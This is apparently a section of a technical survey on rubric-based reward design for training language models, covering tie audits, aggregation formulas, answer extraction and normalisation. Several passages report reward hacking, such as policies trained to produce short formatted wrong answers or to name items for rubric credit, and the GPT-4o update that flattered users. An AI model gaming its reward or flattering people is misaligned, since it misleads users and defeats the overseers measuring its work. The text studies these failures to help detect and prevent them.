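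The developer should separate ties with identical verdicts from ties in which different verdicts add up to the same total. On the fever rubric, a response that includes only the emergency warning ties with one that includes only the dose and the fluids. If doctors consistently prefer the response with the warning, the weights or the formula need changing. If two responses have the same verdict on every criterion and doctors still prefer one, a criterion is missing or too coarse.

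Two experts should independently rank the responses in each tied pair. If the responses were equally good, the experts would agree about half the time by chance. With 100 pairs, the 95% margin around that rate is about 10 percentage points, so 70% agreement would be clear evidence that the rubric overlooks something. The experts' reasons then suggest new criteria, though experts can also agree because they share tastes.

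The pairs should include high-scoring responses, since training will produce many of them. A developer can get some before training by showing the policy the rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical setting, this alone tripled the panel's score.

Ties of this kind seem to be common. *RuACT* (2026), which presents a method for using criteria that do not distinguish between responses, reports that 61% of criteria in its training data gave every response to a prompt the same verdict. Where every response passed, a separate judge that made finer distinctions still found differences in quality in 71% of cases, compared with 29% where every response failed. Experts would probably report fewer differences, because a judge asked to find them tends to find some. Still, responses that all pass are a good place to start looking for differences that the rubric misses.

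High scores can also hide serious faults. *SoK* describes a Polish study in which a judge, given the official examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points.

More familiar audits miss such omissions because they examine only what the rubric contains. For *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert-written rubrics in law and finance, independent experts reviewed each finished criterion and agreed with 93.9% of the judgements that it was valid. This figure supports the listed criteria but doesn't measure whether others are missing. Expert authorship doesn't guarantee good weights either. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), a panel of five people rated how necessary each criterion was. In 10 of the 48 human-written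 rubrics that allowed a comparison, criteria the panel rated less necessary tended to earn more credit.

Another common check is how often a rubric's scores pick the better response in a collection of known preferences. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) recommends this as a measure of discriminative power. A rubric can do well on this check because most pairs differ in obvious ways. When the experts compare tied pairs, they spend their time on the cases that the rubric cannot separate.

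The audit still cannot show that the rubric tolerates a fault if none of the sampled responses has that fault. For example, if the untrained policy never pads its answers, no pair will show that the rubric tolerates padding. The developer should therefore repeat the ranking with responses from a later checkpoint.

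## Testing how criterion verdicts are combined

Even when the criteria are right and the grader judges each one correctly, the formula that combines the verdicts into one number can make the reward favour the worse of two responses. The swap test for this step changes only the formula and keeps the criteria and verdicts fixed. Few studies do exactly this. The study with the most controls changed the grader's task as well as the formula, so its results are harder to interpret than they first appear.

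### How easy criteria make up for a vital one

Under a weighted sum, the expected reward is found by multiplying each criterion's share of the total weight by $p_i$, the probability that the response meets criterion $i$, and adding the results. If two criteria have equal weights, the same increase in $p_i$ therefore raises the expected reward equally for either one, even if one requires clinical reasoning and the other a stock phrase. A policy improves fastest on the criteria where improvement is easy, so training pushes it towards the compensation described earlier.

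Suppose we add two criteria to the fever rubric: listing danger signs that apply at any age, such as trouble breathing (weight 3), and suggesting light clothing (weight 2). The total weight is now 15. An alternative rule puts the criteria into two groups, "when to get help" (the emergency warning and the danger signs, weight 8) and "home care" (dose, fluids and clothing, weight 7). A response earns a group's full weight if it meets every criterion in the group, and none of that weight otherwise.

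| Response | Criteria met | Weighted sum | Whole groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Warning, danger signs | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| B | Danger signs, dose, fluids, clothing | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| C | Danger signs, fluids, clothing | 0.47 | 0 |
| D | Warning, fluids, clothing | 0.60 | 0 |

Response B never warns that a baby under three months needs help immediately, yet the weighted sum ranks it first. The group rule ranks A first, but D scores no better than C even though D includes the warning and C omits it. The group rule still lets a high score in one group make up for a low score in another, so B would beat A again if home care had the larger weight.

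Grouping changes which improvements pay. If the response meets each criterion independently of the others, and group $k$ has criteria $I_k$ and total weight $W_k$, then

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j\in I_k,\; j\neq i} p_j$$

Suppose a policy gives the right dose 20% of the time and mentions fluids and clothing 90% of the time each. Under the weighted sum, expected reward rises at a rate of 0.20 with the probability of giving the right dose and 0.13 with the probability of mentioning clothing. Under the group rule, the rates are 0.38 and 0.08, because mentioning clothing adds no reward unless the dose is also right.

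### The ProRubric study

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a rule of this kind in training. Its method, ProRubric, has a language model sort each prompt's criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria became four groups: recognising an emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), tests to expect (36) and clear communication (20). Here too, a response can make up for failing one group by meeting others. A response that failed the emergency group and met the other three would still score 174/233, or 0.75.

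The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on the same medical prompts under each reward, with three runs per reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the policies on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on each prompt's own detailed criteria, the kind that training rewards. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, which include whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had not graded any responses during training, but it had sorted the criteria into groups and written ProRubric's paragraphs. When another model did the sorting and writing in one run, appropriateness changed by less than two points.

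| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Share of lost appropriateness recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 0% |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 32% |
| Same criteria, scored as one list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 38% |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 38% |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 30% |
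| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 4% |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | None |

Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points, mostly in the first 50 steps. The two versions that kept the criteria's wording recovered between a third and two fifths of the loss. ProRubric did no better than scoring the original list as a whole, and the policy it trained still scored 17.3 points below the untrained model. At 8 billion parameters, ProRubric recovered about half of the loss.

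A second judge from another company, GPT-5.6-luna, gave every policy much lower scores, but those scores imply similar recoveries of about 41% for word-for-word grouping and 31% for ProRubric. The general finding therefore doesn't depend on using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, although the order of the methods does.

The researchers conclude from the last two rows of the table that neither length nor weights caused the loss, but neither control is strong enough to support that conclusion. Halving the length limit shortened responses to about 6,800 characters, still more than twice the roughly 3,000 that the untrained model wrote. The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria, which made up only 13.5% of the list. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have ended with about 38% of the total weight, so a policy could still have earned most of the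 reward without meeting them.

A penalty for drifting from the untrained model restored appropriateness when it was strong enough. With the weighted sum and the strongest penalty, appropriateness was 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4 and responses had shrunk to about 4,100 characters. The researchers say the penalty worked only by stopping the policy from learning, which is mostly right, since coverage rose by less than two points. The runs with high appropriateness also had short answers, so length is still a plausible part of the cause.

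### Editing answers to see what the reward favours

The same study includes a cheaper test that needs no training. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, made one kind of edit at a time, and recorded how each reward changed. These are the average changes on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped word for word | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
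| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Paraphrasing should not change the score, so differences of about one point mean little. Under the weighted sum, a policy could drop the key advice, name one more item and raise its score substantially. Grouping removes the reward for naming items, but deleting the key advice barely lowers the score under word-for-word grouping. This is probably because most groups were already incomplete in the untrained model's answers, so they earned no credit that the deletion could remove.

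The researchers repeated the test in three other domains, with 300 prompts in each, and compared the results with the effects of training in those domains. For this comparison, they measured appropriateness as the score on four general criteria, such as addressing the main request first and leaving out unhelpful material.

| Domain | Appropriateness after weighted-sum training | Appropriateness after ProRubric training | Weighted-sum reward for naming an item | Weighted-sum reward for adding unrequested substance |
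|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Naming items earns the most reward in medicine, which also had the largest loss. It earns none in science, where criteria require things like a derivation, yet science lost more than dialogue. The researchers attribute the science loss to the other behavior that earns reward, including correct material that no criterion requested. But writing gives nearly the largest reward for such material, and appropriateness rose there. The editing test is therefore good for finding out what a reward encourages, but much less reliable for predicting the effects of training.

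The case against the weighted sum is also limited in science, where changing the aggregation but keeping the wording recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 lost points. Rewriting the criteria one by one also recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric, which changed both, recovered 7.5. The science rubrics have fewer criteria, 7.5 per question against 27 to 32 elsewhere, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the kind of rubric. On ResearchQA, where broad coverage is the goal, the weighted sum did slightly better than ProRubric (62.9 against 61.1).

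### Missing criteria or the wrong formula?

When judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model, Mahmoud and colleagues blamed under-specified rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes this explanation because appropriateness changed when only the aggregation did. Both explanations can be right, and the study includes runs that show this. In some of them, the researchers added one fixed criterion to every rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking.

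| Appropriateness | Without the extra criterion | With the extra criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding a criterion to the ordinary weighted sum recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as word-for-word grouping. The two changes together recovered 17.1 points, or 61% of the loss, without lowering coverage. The researchers don't count the extra criterion as part of their method because it resembles the physicians' criteria used in the evaluation. That is a fair reason not to claim credit for the gain, but for attribution, the rubric's omission of a criterion that captures what physicians want is still a specification error. The added criterion also carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, so one with a more ordinary, smaller weight might have recovered less.

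### A change in the grader's task

The study's attribution to aggregation has a more serious weakness, because the grader's task also changed between methods. With the weighted sum, the training grader returned a verdict on every criterion. With word-for-word grouping, it was told that all the criteria in a group must hold, and it returned one verdict for the group. With the single list, it returned one score from 1 to 10. The last two methods used no formula to combine verdicts on individual criteria. In the notation used earlier, both $f$ and $g$ changed, so the 8.9 points recovered by grouping could come from either.

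The difference matters because a grader doesn't apply an all-must-hold rule the way a formula does. The most common kind of undeserved credit that Mahmoud and colleagues found was full credit for a partly met compound criterion, and a group of eight criteria is a very large compound criterion. A formula errs toward too little credit. If a grader recognises each of eight met criteria 90% of the time, independently, multiplying its verdicts gives the group credit only $0.9^8 = 43\%$ of the time.

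The results suggest that strict grouping isn't essential. Scoring the whole list at once, with no all-or-nothing rule, did as well as ProRubric, and a version of ProRubric with four levels of credit per group scored about the same, at 36.3. The researchers therefore don't claim that strict conjunction is the better rule. They say that the successful versions all avoid scoring each criterion alone and summing the scores. A grader that reads the answer as a whole may also notice a buried referral that it would pass on a checklist, which would be an improvement in grading.

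To separate the two, a developer can have the grader judge every criterion once, store the verdicts, and compute both the weighted sum and the grouped score from them. Comparing the scores on stored responses shows how often the two formulas rank a pair of responses to the same prompt differently. Training one policy on each formula then shows the effect of aggregation alone. If training on the computed grouped score recovers about nine points, the formula explains the gain. A much smaller recovery would mean that the gain probably came from the change in the grader's task. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't include this run.

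### Changing only the formula

Experiments that use programs to compute rewards come close to this design, because they have no judge whose task could change. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with an equal-weight sum of three rewards, for a right answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had switched to short, neatly formatted wrong answers. Its average accuracy on three test sets fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% afterwards. But the same sum raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, a weaker starting model, from 8.5% to 15.9%, so letting high scores on some rewards offset low scores on others doesn't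 always lead to a collapse.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain the collapse with a simplified policy that can either pursue the main reward or settle for an easy one. Let $\rho$ be the chance that an honest attempt earns the main reward, and $\eta$ the chance that a response earns both. For any rule $f$ that treats the two rewards alike, the easy option leads by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big]$$

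If a policy solves 30% of the problems it attempts and no response can earn both rewards, honest attempts average 0.3 under a plain sum and short guesses average 1, which gives the lead of 0.7 that the formula predicts. Li and colleagues prove that the average GRPO update then drives this simplified policy to short guesses from any starting point.

Their fix counts the brevity reward only when the answer is correct. With it, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22.0% under the plain sum, and its responses were 44% shorter than those of a policy trained only for correctness. Lowering the weight on brevity only delayed the collapse. This is strong evidence that the formula alone can cause reward hacking, but this setting is easier than one with a rubric, because it is clear which reward is the main one and a program checks it exactly.

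Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, made the comparison with rubrics. A small grader scored each criterion between 0 and 1, and every formula used the same kind of score from the same grader. The formula they propose, GEAR, reduces the credit for a criterion when the response fails a prerequisite. In one of their examples, the conclusion that low potassium is unlikely to be causing a patient's symptoms depends on first explaining that the patient's potassium reading is normal. If $p_i$ is the grader's score for criterion $i$, the adjusted score is

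$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

The product is taken over the criterion's prerequisites $j$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit the criterion keeps when prerequisite $j$ fails, which is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. If the conclusion scores 0.9 and its strong prerequisite scores only 0.1, the adjusted score is $0.9 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2) = 0.25$. If the prerequisite also scored 0.9, the adjusted score would be 0.83.

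These are average scores on medical, writing and legal rubrics, over three runs each:

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| No credit if a prerequisite fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR (reduced credit) | 72.6 | 73.9 |
| Weighted sum, prerequisites written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |

Strict gating did worse than the plain sum. Lv and colleagues suggest that it discards valid partial credit when the grader is unreliable, which fits the arithmetic above for multiplied verdicts. In the ProRubric study, coverage rose slightly when the grader itself applied an all-must-hold rule. The two rules aren't identical, but the contrast is another reason to suspect that the grader's new task partly caused the rise.

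Random prerequisites gave Qwen2.5-7B a score of only 65.6, so reducing credit arbitrarily doesn't help. Writing the real prerequisites into the criteria, while keeping an ordinary weighted sum, achieved about half of GEAR's gain. A developer can therefore repair much of this fault in either the rubric or the formula, so a successful repair in one doesn't prove that the fault was there.

Most of these outcomes are themselves rubric scores, and rubric scores rose in the ProRubric study while appropriateness fell. A blind comparison of 250 pairs is somewhat reassuring because people preferred GEAR's responses in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties, but they judged fit with the rubric, not medical or legal accuracy. Policies trained with GEAR also beat policies trained on a weighted sum by 6.3 points on HealthBench's official score, even though that score is itself a weighted sum. Reducing compensation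 can't easily explain that gain, because the official score allows compensation. More likely, the new formula helped mainly by correcting some of the small grader's errors, since its prerequisites catch conclusions with no visible support, which the grader often shouldn't have credited.

### Equal weights with unequal effects

Even a plain average can give criteria unequal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* studies graders that return a continuous score, which is positive for yes, negative for no, and further from zero when the grader is more confident. The gain of a criterion, $\Delta_k$, is its average score among responses that meet it minus its average score among those that don't. The gain might be 10 for an obvious criterion and 2 for a subtle one, which gives the obvious criterion five times the influence.

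Suppose response $i$ truly meets $S_i$ of the $K$ criteria and response $j$ meets $S_j$. Let $t_k$ be 1 if only $i$ meets criterion $k$, −1 if only $j$ does, and 0 otherwise. With $\bar\Delta$ for the average gain and $\varepsilon$ for the difference between a score and the grader's usual score in that case, the difference in reward splits exactly into three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)\,t_k}_{\text{gain imbalance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residual}}$$

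In this invented example, unmet criteria score 0 on average:

| Criterion | Gain | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises fluids | 10 | 1 (not met) | 9 (met) |
| Emergency warning | 2 | 3 (met) | −1 (not met) |
| Danger signs | 3 | 3 (met) | 0 (not met) |
| Average | 5 | 2.33 | 2.67 |

Response A meets two criteria and B meets one, so the base signal favours A by 5/3, or 1.67. The gain imbalance favours B by 3.33, because the one criterion B meets is the easy one to judge. The residual favours A by 1.33. The total is −0.33, so B wins.

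Dividing each score by its criterion's gain corrects the example, where A would then win by 0.87 to 0.13, but it made rankings worse on real data, even with gains calculated from correct labels. With Qwen3.6-27B as the grader, the share of response groups in exactly the right order fell from 84.9% to 79.1% on one dataset and from 37.0% to 22.0% on another. This happened because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise, so the division removes the second term of the equation but enlarges the third. After the division, 2 points of noise count as much as a whole criterion on the emergency warning, but only a fifth of one on fluids.

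Capping extreme scores worked better. The paper's method sets upper and lower limits based on each group's scores, so that no single criterion can dominate, and this raised the second figure from 37.0% to 42.1%. Policies trained with capping averaged 52.2 over three runs on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, compared with 45.8 for those trained with the uncapped average and 43.3 before training.

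The ranking tests treat the response that meets more criteria as the better one, so meeting one criterion can compensate for missing another. The tests can therefore show only whether the program preserves a simple count of met criteria. They test for processing error, with that count taken as the designers' stated rule.

For yes-or-no verdicts, a criterion's gain equals its Youden's index $J$. If $J$ is 0.5 for the emergency warning (weight 5) and 0.95 for fluids (weight 2), their effective weights are 2.5 and 1.9. The warning was meant to count 2.5 times as much as fluids, but it counts only 1.3 times as much. A developer who saw only the effect on the policy's behaviour might raise the warning's weight, although the grader is the cause.

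### Added reward signals and sycophancy in GPT-4o

The best-known failure of a combined reward in a released product is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which is a criticism of what the reward measured. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds an explanation based on how signals combined. The update had introduced an extra reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, "which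 had been holding sycophancy in check".

When reward signals are summed, a new signal can outweigh an old one without changing it. If the primary reward favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 0.2, and user ratings favour the flattering answer by 0.3, the total favours flattery by 0.1. This can happen even when both signals are useful. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

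This well-known episode is limited evidence about aggregation because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, changed several things at once, and reports no training run with only one of the changes removed. Before release, offline evaluations and a small user trial looked good, although some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations used to decide on the release tracked sycophancy. A swap test would have required training the same update with and without the user-rating reward, and then again with that reward counted only when the primary signal was already satisfied.

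## Checking extraction, normalisation and other steps around the score

The rule that combines verdicts is one step in a longer program. Before grading, the program extracts the answer from the response. After grading, it turns scores into advantages and assigns each reward or penalty to a stretch of text. These steps are roughly like data capture, editing and weighting in a survey. Most of them are easy to check because a developer can rerun them on stored responses without training anything.

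### Finding the answer

When a problem has an answer key, the checker extracts the final answer from the working, normalises it and compares it with the key. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four configurations of common maths checkers by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is a false negative, with no human judgement needed.

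| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Rewrites that got any verdict | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| String comparison from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% | Spaces and punctuation (50%) |
| Cascade of text, numeric and algebraic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% | Crashes on unreduced forms (52%) |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX (formula notation) | 79.9% | 100% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

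The last two rows are for the same library with different settings, yet their results differed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Most of the LaTeX configuration's failures came from things like a trailing full stop, which is much easier to fix than the difficulty of parsing LaTeX that earlier work had blamed for lost answers.

The range in the table is probably wider than a developer would see in practice. Xin scored each checker only on the answer forms within its stated scope, so the inputs differed slightly among the four. About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic, and without them acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%. Models also add stray line breaks less often than the test did.

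The cascade accepted every rewrite on which it returned a verdict, and crashed on the rest. If the surrounding code records a crash as a zero, the result is a false negative, and if it drops the response, the group shrinks. The cascade also accepted some wrong answers, because it allowed a relative difference of one part in 10,000. It accepted all answers that were off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected them all when it was lower.

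Gupta and Joshi report that, on real model outputs, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based maths checkers accept are correct. However, the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, and 35% to 58% in general science. The effect on training seems modest. In one study they describe, repairing the false negatives raised a policy's score from 51.8 to 54.5, and in another, using a far more accurate checker than Math-Verify added only 0.8 points. Failures also cluster by prompt, and when a checker rejects every response to a prompt, the policy gets no update from it rather than a wrong one.

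Extraction faults can also look like reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi note that policies learn to put their answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for. Suppose a policy solves half of its problems throughout training, but boxes 80% of its answers at the start and all of them at the end. Its reward rises from 0.40 to 0.50 only because it no longer loses credit for correct answers that it didn't box. A reference that can extract answers in any format would score it at 0.50 at both checkpoints.

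To check this step, a developer can replay stored outputs through two configurations. The outputs must be raw responses, since an extracted answer has already passed through the step under test. The developer counts disagreements and crashes separately and reads a sample of each. Because two configurations can share a fault, the developer can also include some of Xin's rewrites, for which the correct verdict is known.

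Rubric rewards need a similar check on the grader's reply, because a program has to parse that text too. A grader that writes 26 explanations and verdicts in one call may reach its output limit before it finishes. If the program treats a missing verdict as "false", the criteria at the end of the rubric will fail more often than they should. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report the grader's output limit and the share of invalid replies.

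### Responses that reach the length limit

Training also caps the length of the policy's responses. A response that reaches the cap may stop before its final answer, and a program that then gives it zero scores sound reasoning the same as nonsense. Gupta and Joshi describe this penalty as a source of reward noise. One remedy is to leave truncated responses out of the update. This helped when the limit was short but not when it was long, possibly because a response that reaches a very long limit has usually gone wrong anyway.

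Unlike random noise, truncation depends on response length, which the policy controls. Giving every unfinished response a zero in effect penalises length, even if no designer intended that. Under a rubric, truncation removes whatever comes last. A fever answer that ends with the emergency warning would lose the points for its most valuable criterion, and a developer reading the verdicts would conclude that the policy had left out the warning.

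The developer should therefore record what share of responses reaches the length limit at each checkpoint. The policy can then finish a sample of those responses under a longer limit, and the same grader can score the finished versions. If the scores rise sharply, the policy is losing deserved credit because of the limit. Evaluations need the same check because they can also cut responses off, as happened in Messing's multiple-choice test.

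### Normalising the scores

GRPO normalises each response's score by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can lose information when a reward has several parts. In its example, a policy writes two responses, and each can earn two yes-or-no rewards, for a total of 0, 1 or 2.

| Totals | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
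|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 1.41 | −0.71 and +0.71 |

Training reinforces a response that earns both rewards no more strongly than one that earns a single reward. (These figures use the sample standard deviation. The version used earlier gives −1 and +1 in both rows.)

Larger groups keep more information, but normalisation can still inflate a trivial difference. If 15 of 16 responses score 0.70 and the other scores 0.71, the higher-scoring response gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$, the highest possible in a group of 16. It would get the same advantage if it scored 1.0. When responses are otherwise tied, one mistaken verdict on a minor criterion can therefore produce the largest possible advantage.

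GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. For response $j$ and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$ with weights $w_k$,

$$A_j = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r}_k)}{\text{std}(\mathbf{r}_k)}$$

where $\mathbf{r}_k$ holds the whole group's scores on reward $k$. A last step rescales these sums across all the prompts in the batch, which keeps the size of the updates stable. In the example, a response that beats the other on both rewards now gets 0.71 twice, or 1.41. A response that leads on only one gets 0.71, because a reward on which the two tie adds nothing.

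Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call external tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for format. Over five runs, GDPO achieved higher rewards than GRPO on both. In a mathematics task with a length reward, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was up to 6.3% higher for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and up to 2.3% higher for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

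The two-response example may not explain these gains. Dropping the division by the standard deviation also separates the two rows of the table, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. In the tool-calling test, the model trained with this simpler change matched GDPO's gains in correctness but failed to learn the format.

An outside comparison is less favourable. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, trained three models on science questions with rewards for format and accuracy. These are their overall scores, which combine the two:

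| Model | GRPO on the summed reward | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 41.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 63.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 68.7 | 68.0 |

DeepSeek's gain came from better formatting. Its accuracy rose by 0.1 points on one test and fell by 1.1 on the other. But Liang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their printed formula for GDPO does the last rescaling within each group instead of across the batch, which would make the advantages in the two-response example identical again. If their code follows the formula, they did not test GDPO as its designers intended.

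Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, trained models to caption images with separate rewards for precision, coverage and fluency. They prove that if the program adds the rewards before normalising them, GRPO cannot distinguish two captions with the same total. A caption with 0.9 for precision and 0.3 for coverage gets the same advantage as a more balanced one with 0.5 and 0.7. Normalising each reward separately improved their results. However, a sum is meant to treat equal totals as equally good, so giving such captions the same advantage is a processing error only if the designers wanted something else.

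GDPO does not always separate responses with equal totals either. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two responses earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. Under their formula with equal weights, each response's two normalised rewards are opposites and cancel, so every advantage is zero, although the paper says GDPO would produce non-zero advantages.

A more serious problem for rubrics is that dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies rare verdicts. If a developer applied GDPO to each criterion in a rubric with 16 responses, a credit that only one response receives would add 3.87 to its advantage before weighting, while a credit that half of them receive would add 1. Under a plain sum, the same credits would add 0.94 and 0.5 relative to the group average. GDPO would therefore roughly double the weight of a single false credit relative to a correct one that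 half the responses receive. The 61% of criteria on which *RuACT* found no difference between responses would be especially vulnerable, since any isolated mistake there would get the full 3.87.

GDPO also doesn't stop a policy from concentrating on whichever reward is easiest. Liu and colleagues found that this could happen even when the harder reward had a larger weight. They recommend giving the easy reward only when the hard one reaches a threshold, much like the rule that counts brevity only in correct answers.

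The order of correction and normalisation also matters. A developer who knows a grader's error rates can invert the expected reward formula to get a corrected reward, $(\tilde r - \rho^+)/J$. This only shifts and rescales the scores, so for positive $J$ GRPO's normalisation cancels the correction and gives the original advantages. A developer who applied the correction before normalisation would therefore see different rewards in the logs but get the same policy. Gupta and Joshi note that the published corrections come after normalisation for this reason.

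The developer can check all of this on stored scores. They compute the advantages under two normalisation rules and look for responses whose advantage changes sign. Groups where a very small difference in score produced a very large advantage are also worth checking, starting with the verdict that caused that difference.

### Gains from a random reward

Even if every step works and the policy improves, the reward may not be the cause. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A coin-toss reward has a $J$ of zero, so the theory of random errors predicts no progress. The gains mostly disappeared on problems from AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

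The paper that first reported the effect attributes it to clipping, the limit that GRPO places on each step. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, the algorithm stops pushing it further in that direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot rise by 20%, because that would take it above 1, so clipping never stops the upward pushes, but it does stop downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.1 is limited in both directions, at 0.08 and 0.12. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so high-probability tokens should gain on balance. Training would then strengthen whatever the policy already tends to do, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in a code-like style that works well on these problems.

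*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper also tests inverted rewards, given only for wrong answers, and rewards for matching the model's most common wrong answer. On a benchmark that the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

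*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the mechanism inside the model and links certain layers to a switch from reasoning to recall. But its test cases are weak evidence of a leak, because it treats questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, and some of these could reflect real improvement.

The third possible explanation for gains from random rewards is model strength. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal, and reports gains from random rewards outside the Qwen family. In its account, clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's output is, which can help a strong model but can also leave a policy stuck on a poor solution. The paper notes that its training data are not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, but this doesn't address the contamination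 argument, which is about the test problems.

Contamination is the best-supported explanation for the original MATH-500 result because it explains why the gains disappeared on newer problems, though it explains less well why some other models improve. The explanations are compatible, since clipping could make a model more likely to reproduce memorised answers. Gupta and Joshi leave the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

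Without settling the debate, a developer can guard against the problem by running a control with the same model, prompts and number of steps, but a random reward. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with the correct reward gained 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than with the random one, so crediting the correct reward with the full gain would greatly overstate its effect. Rad and colleagues' experiment already includes such a control, the run with a $J$ of zero. That run gained only 0.6 points, compared with 8.0 for correct rewards, so nearly all of the gain came from the reward.

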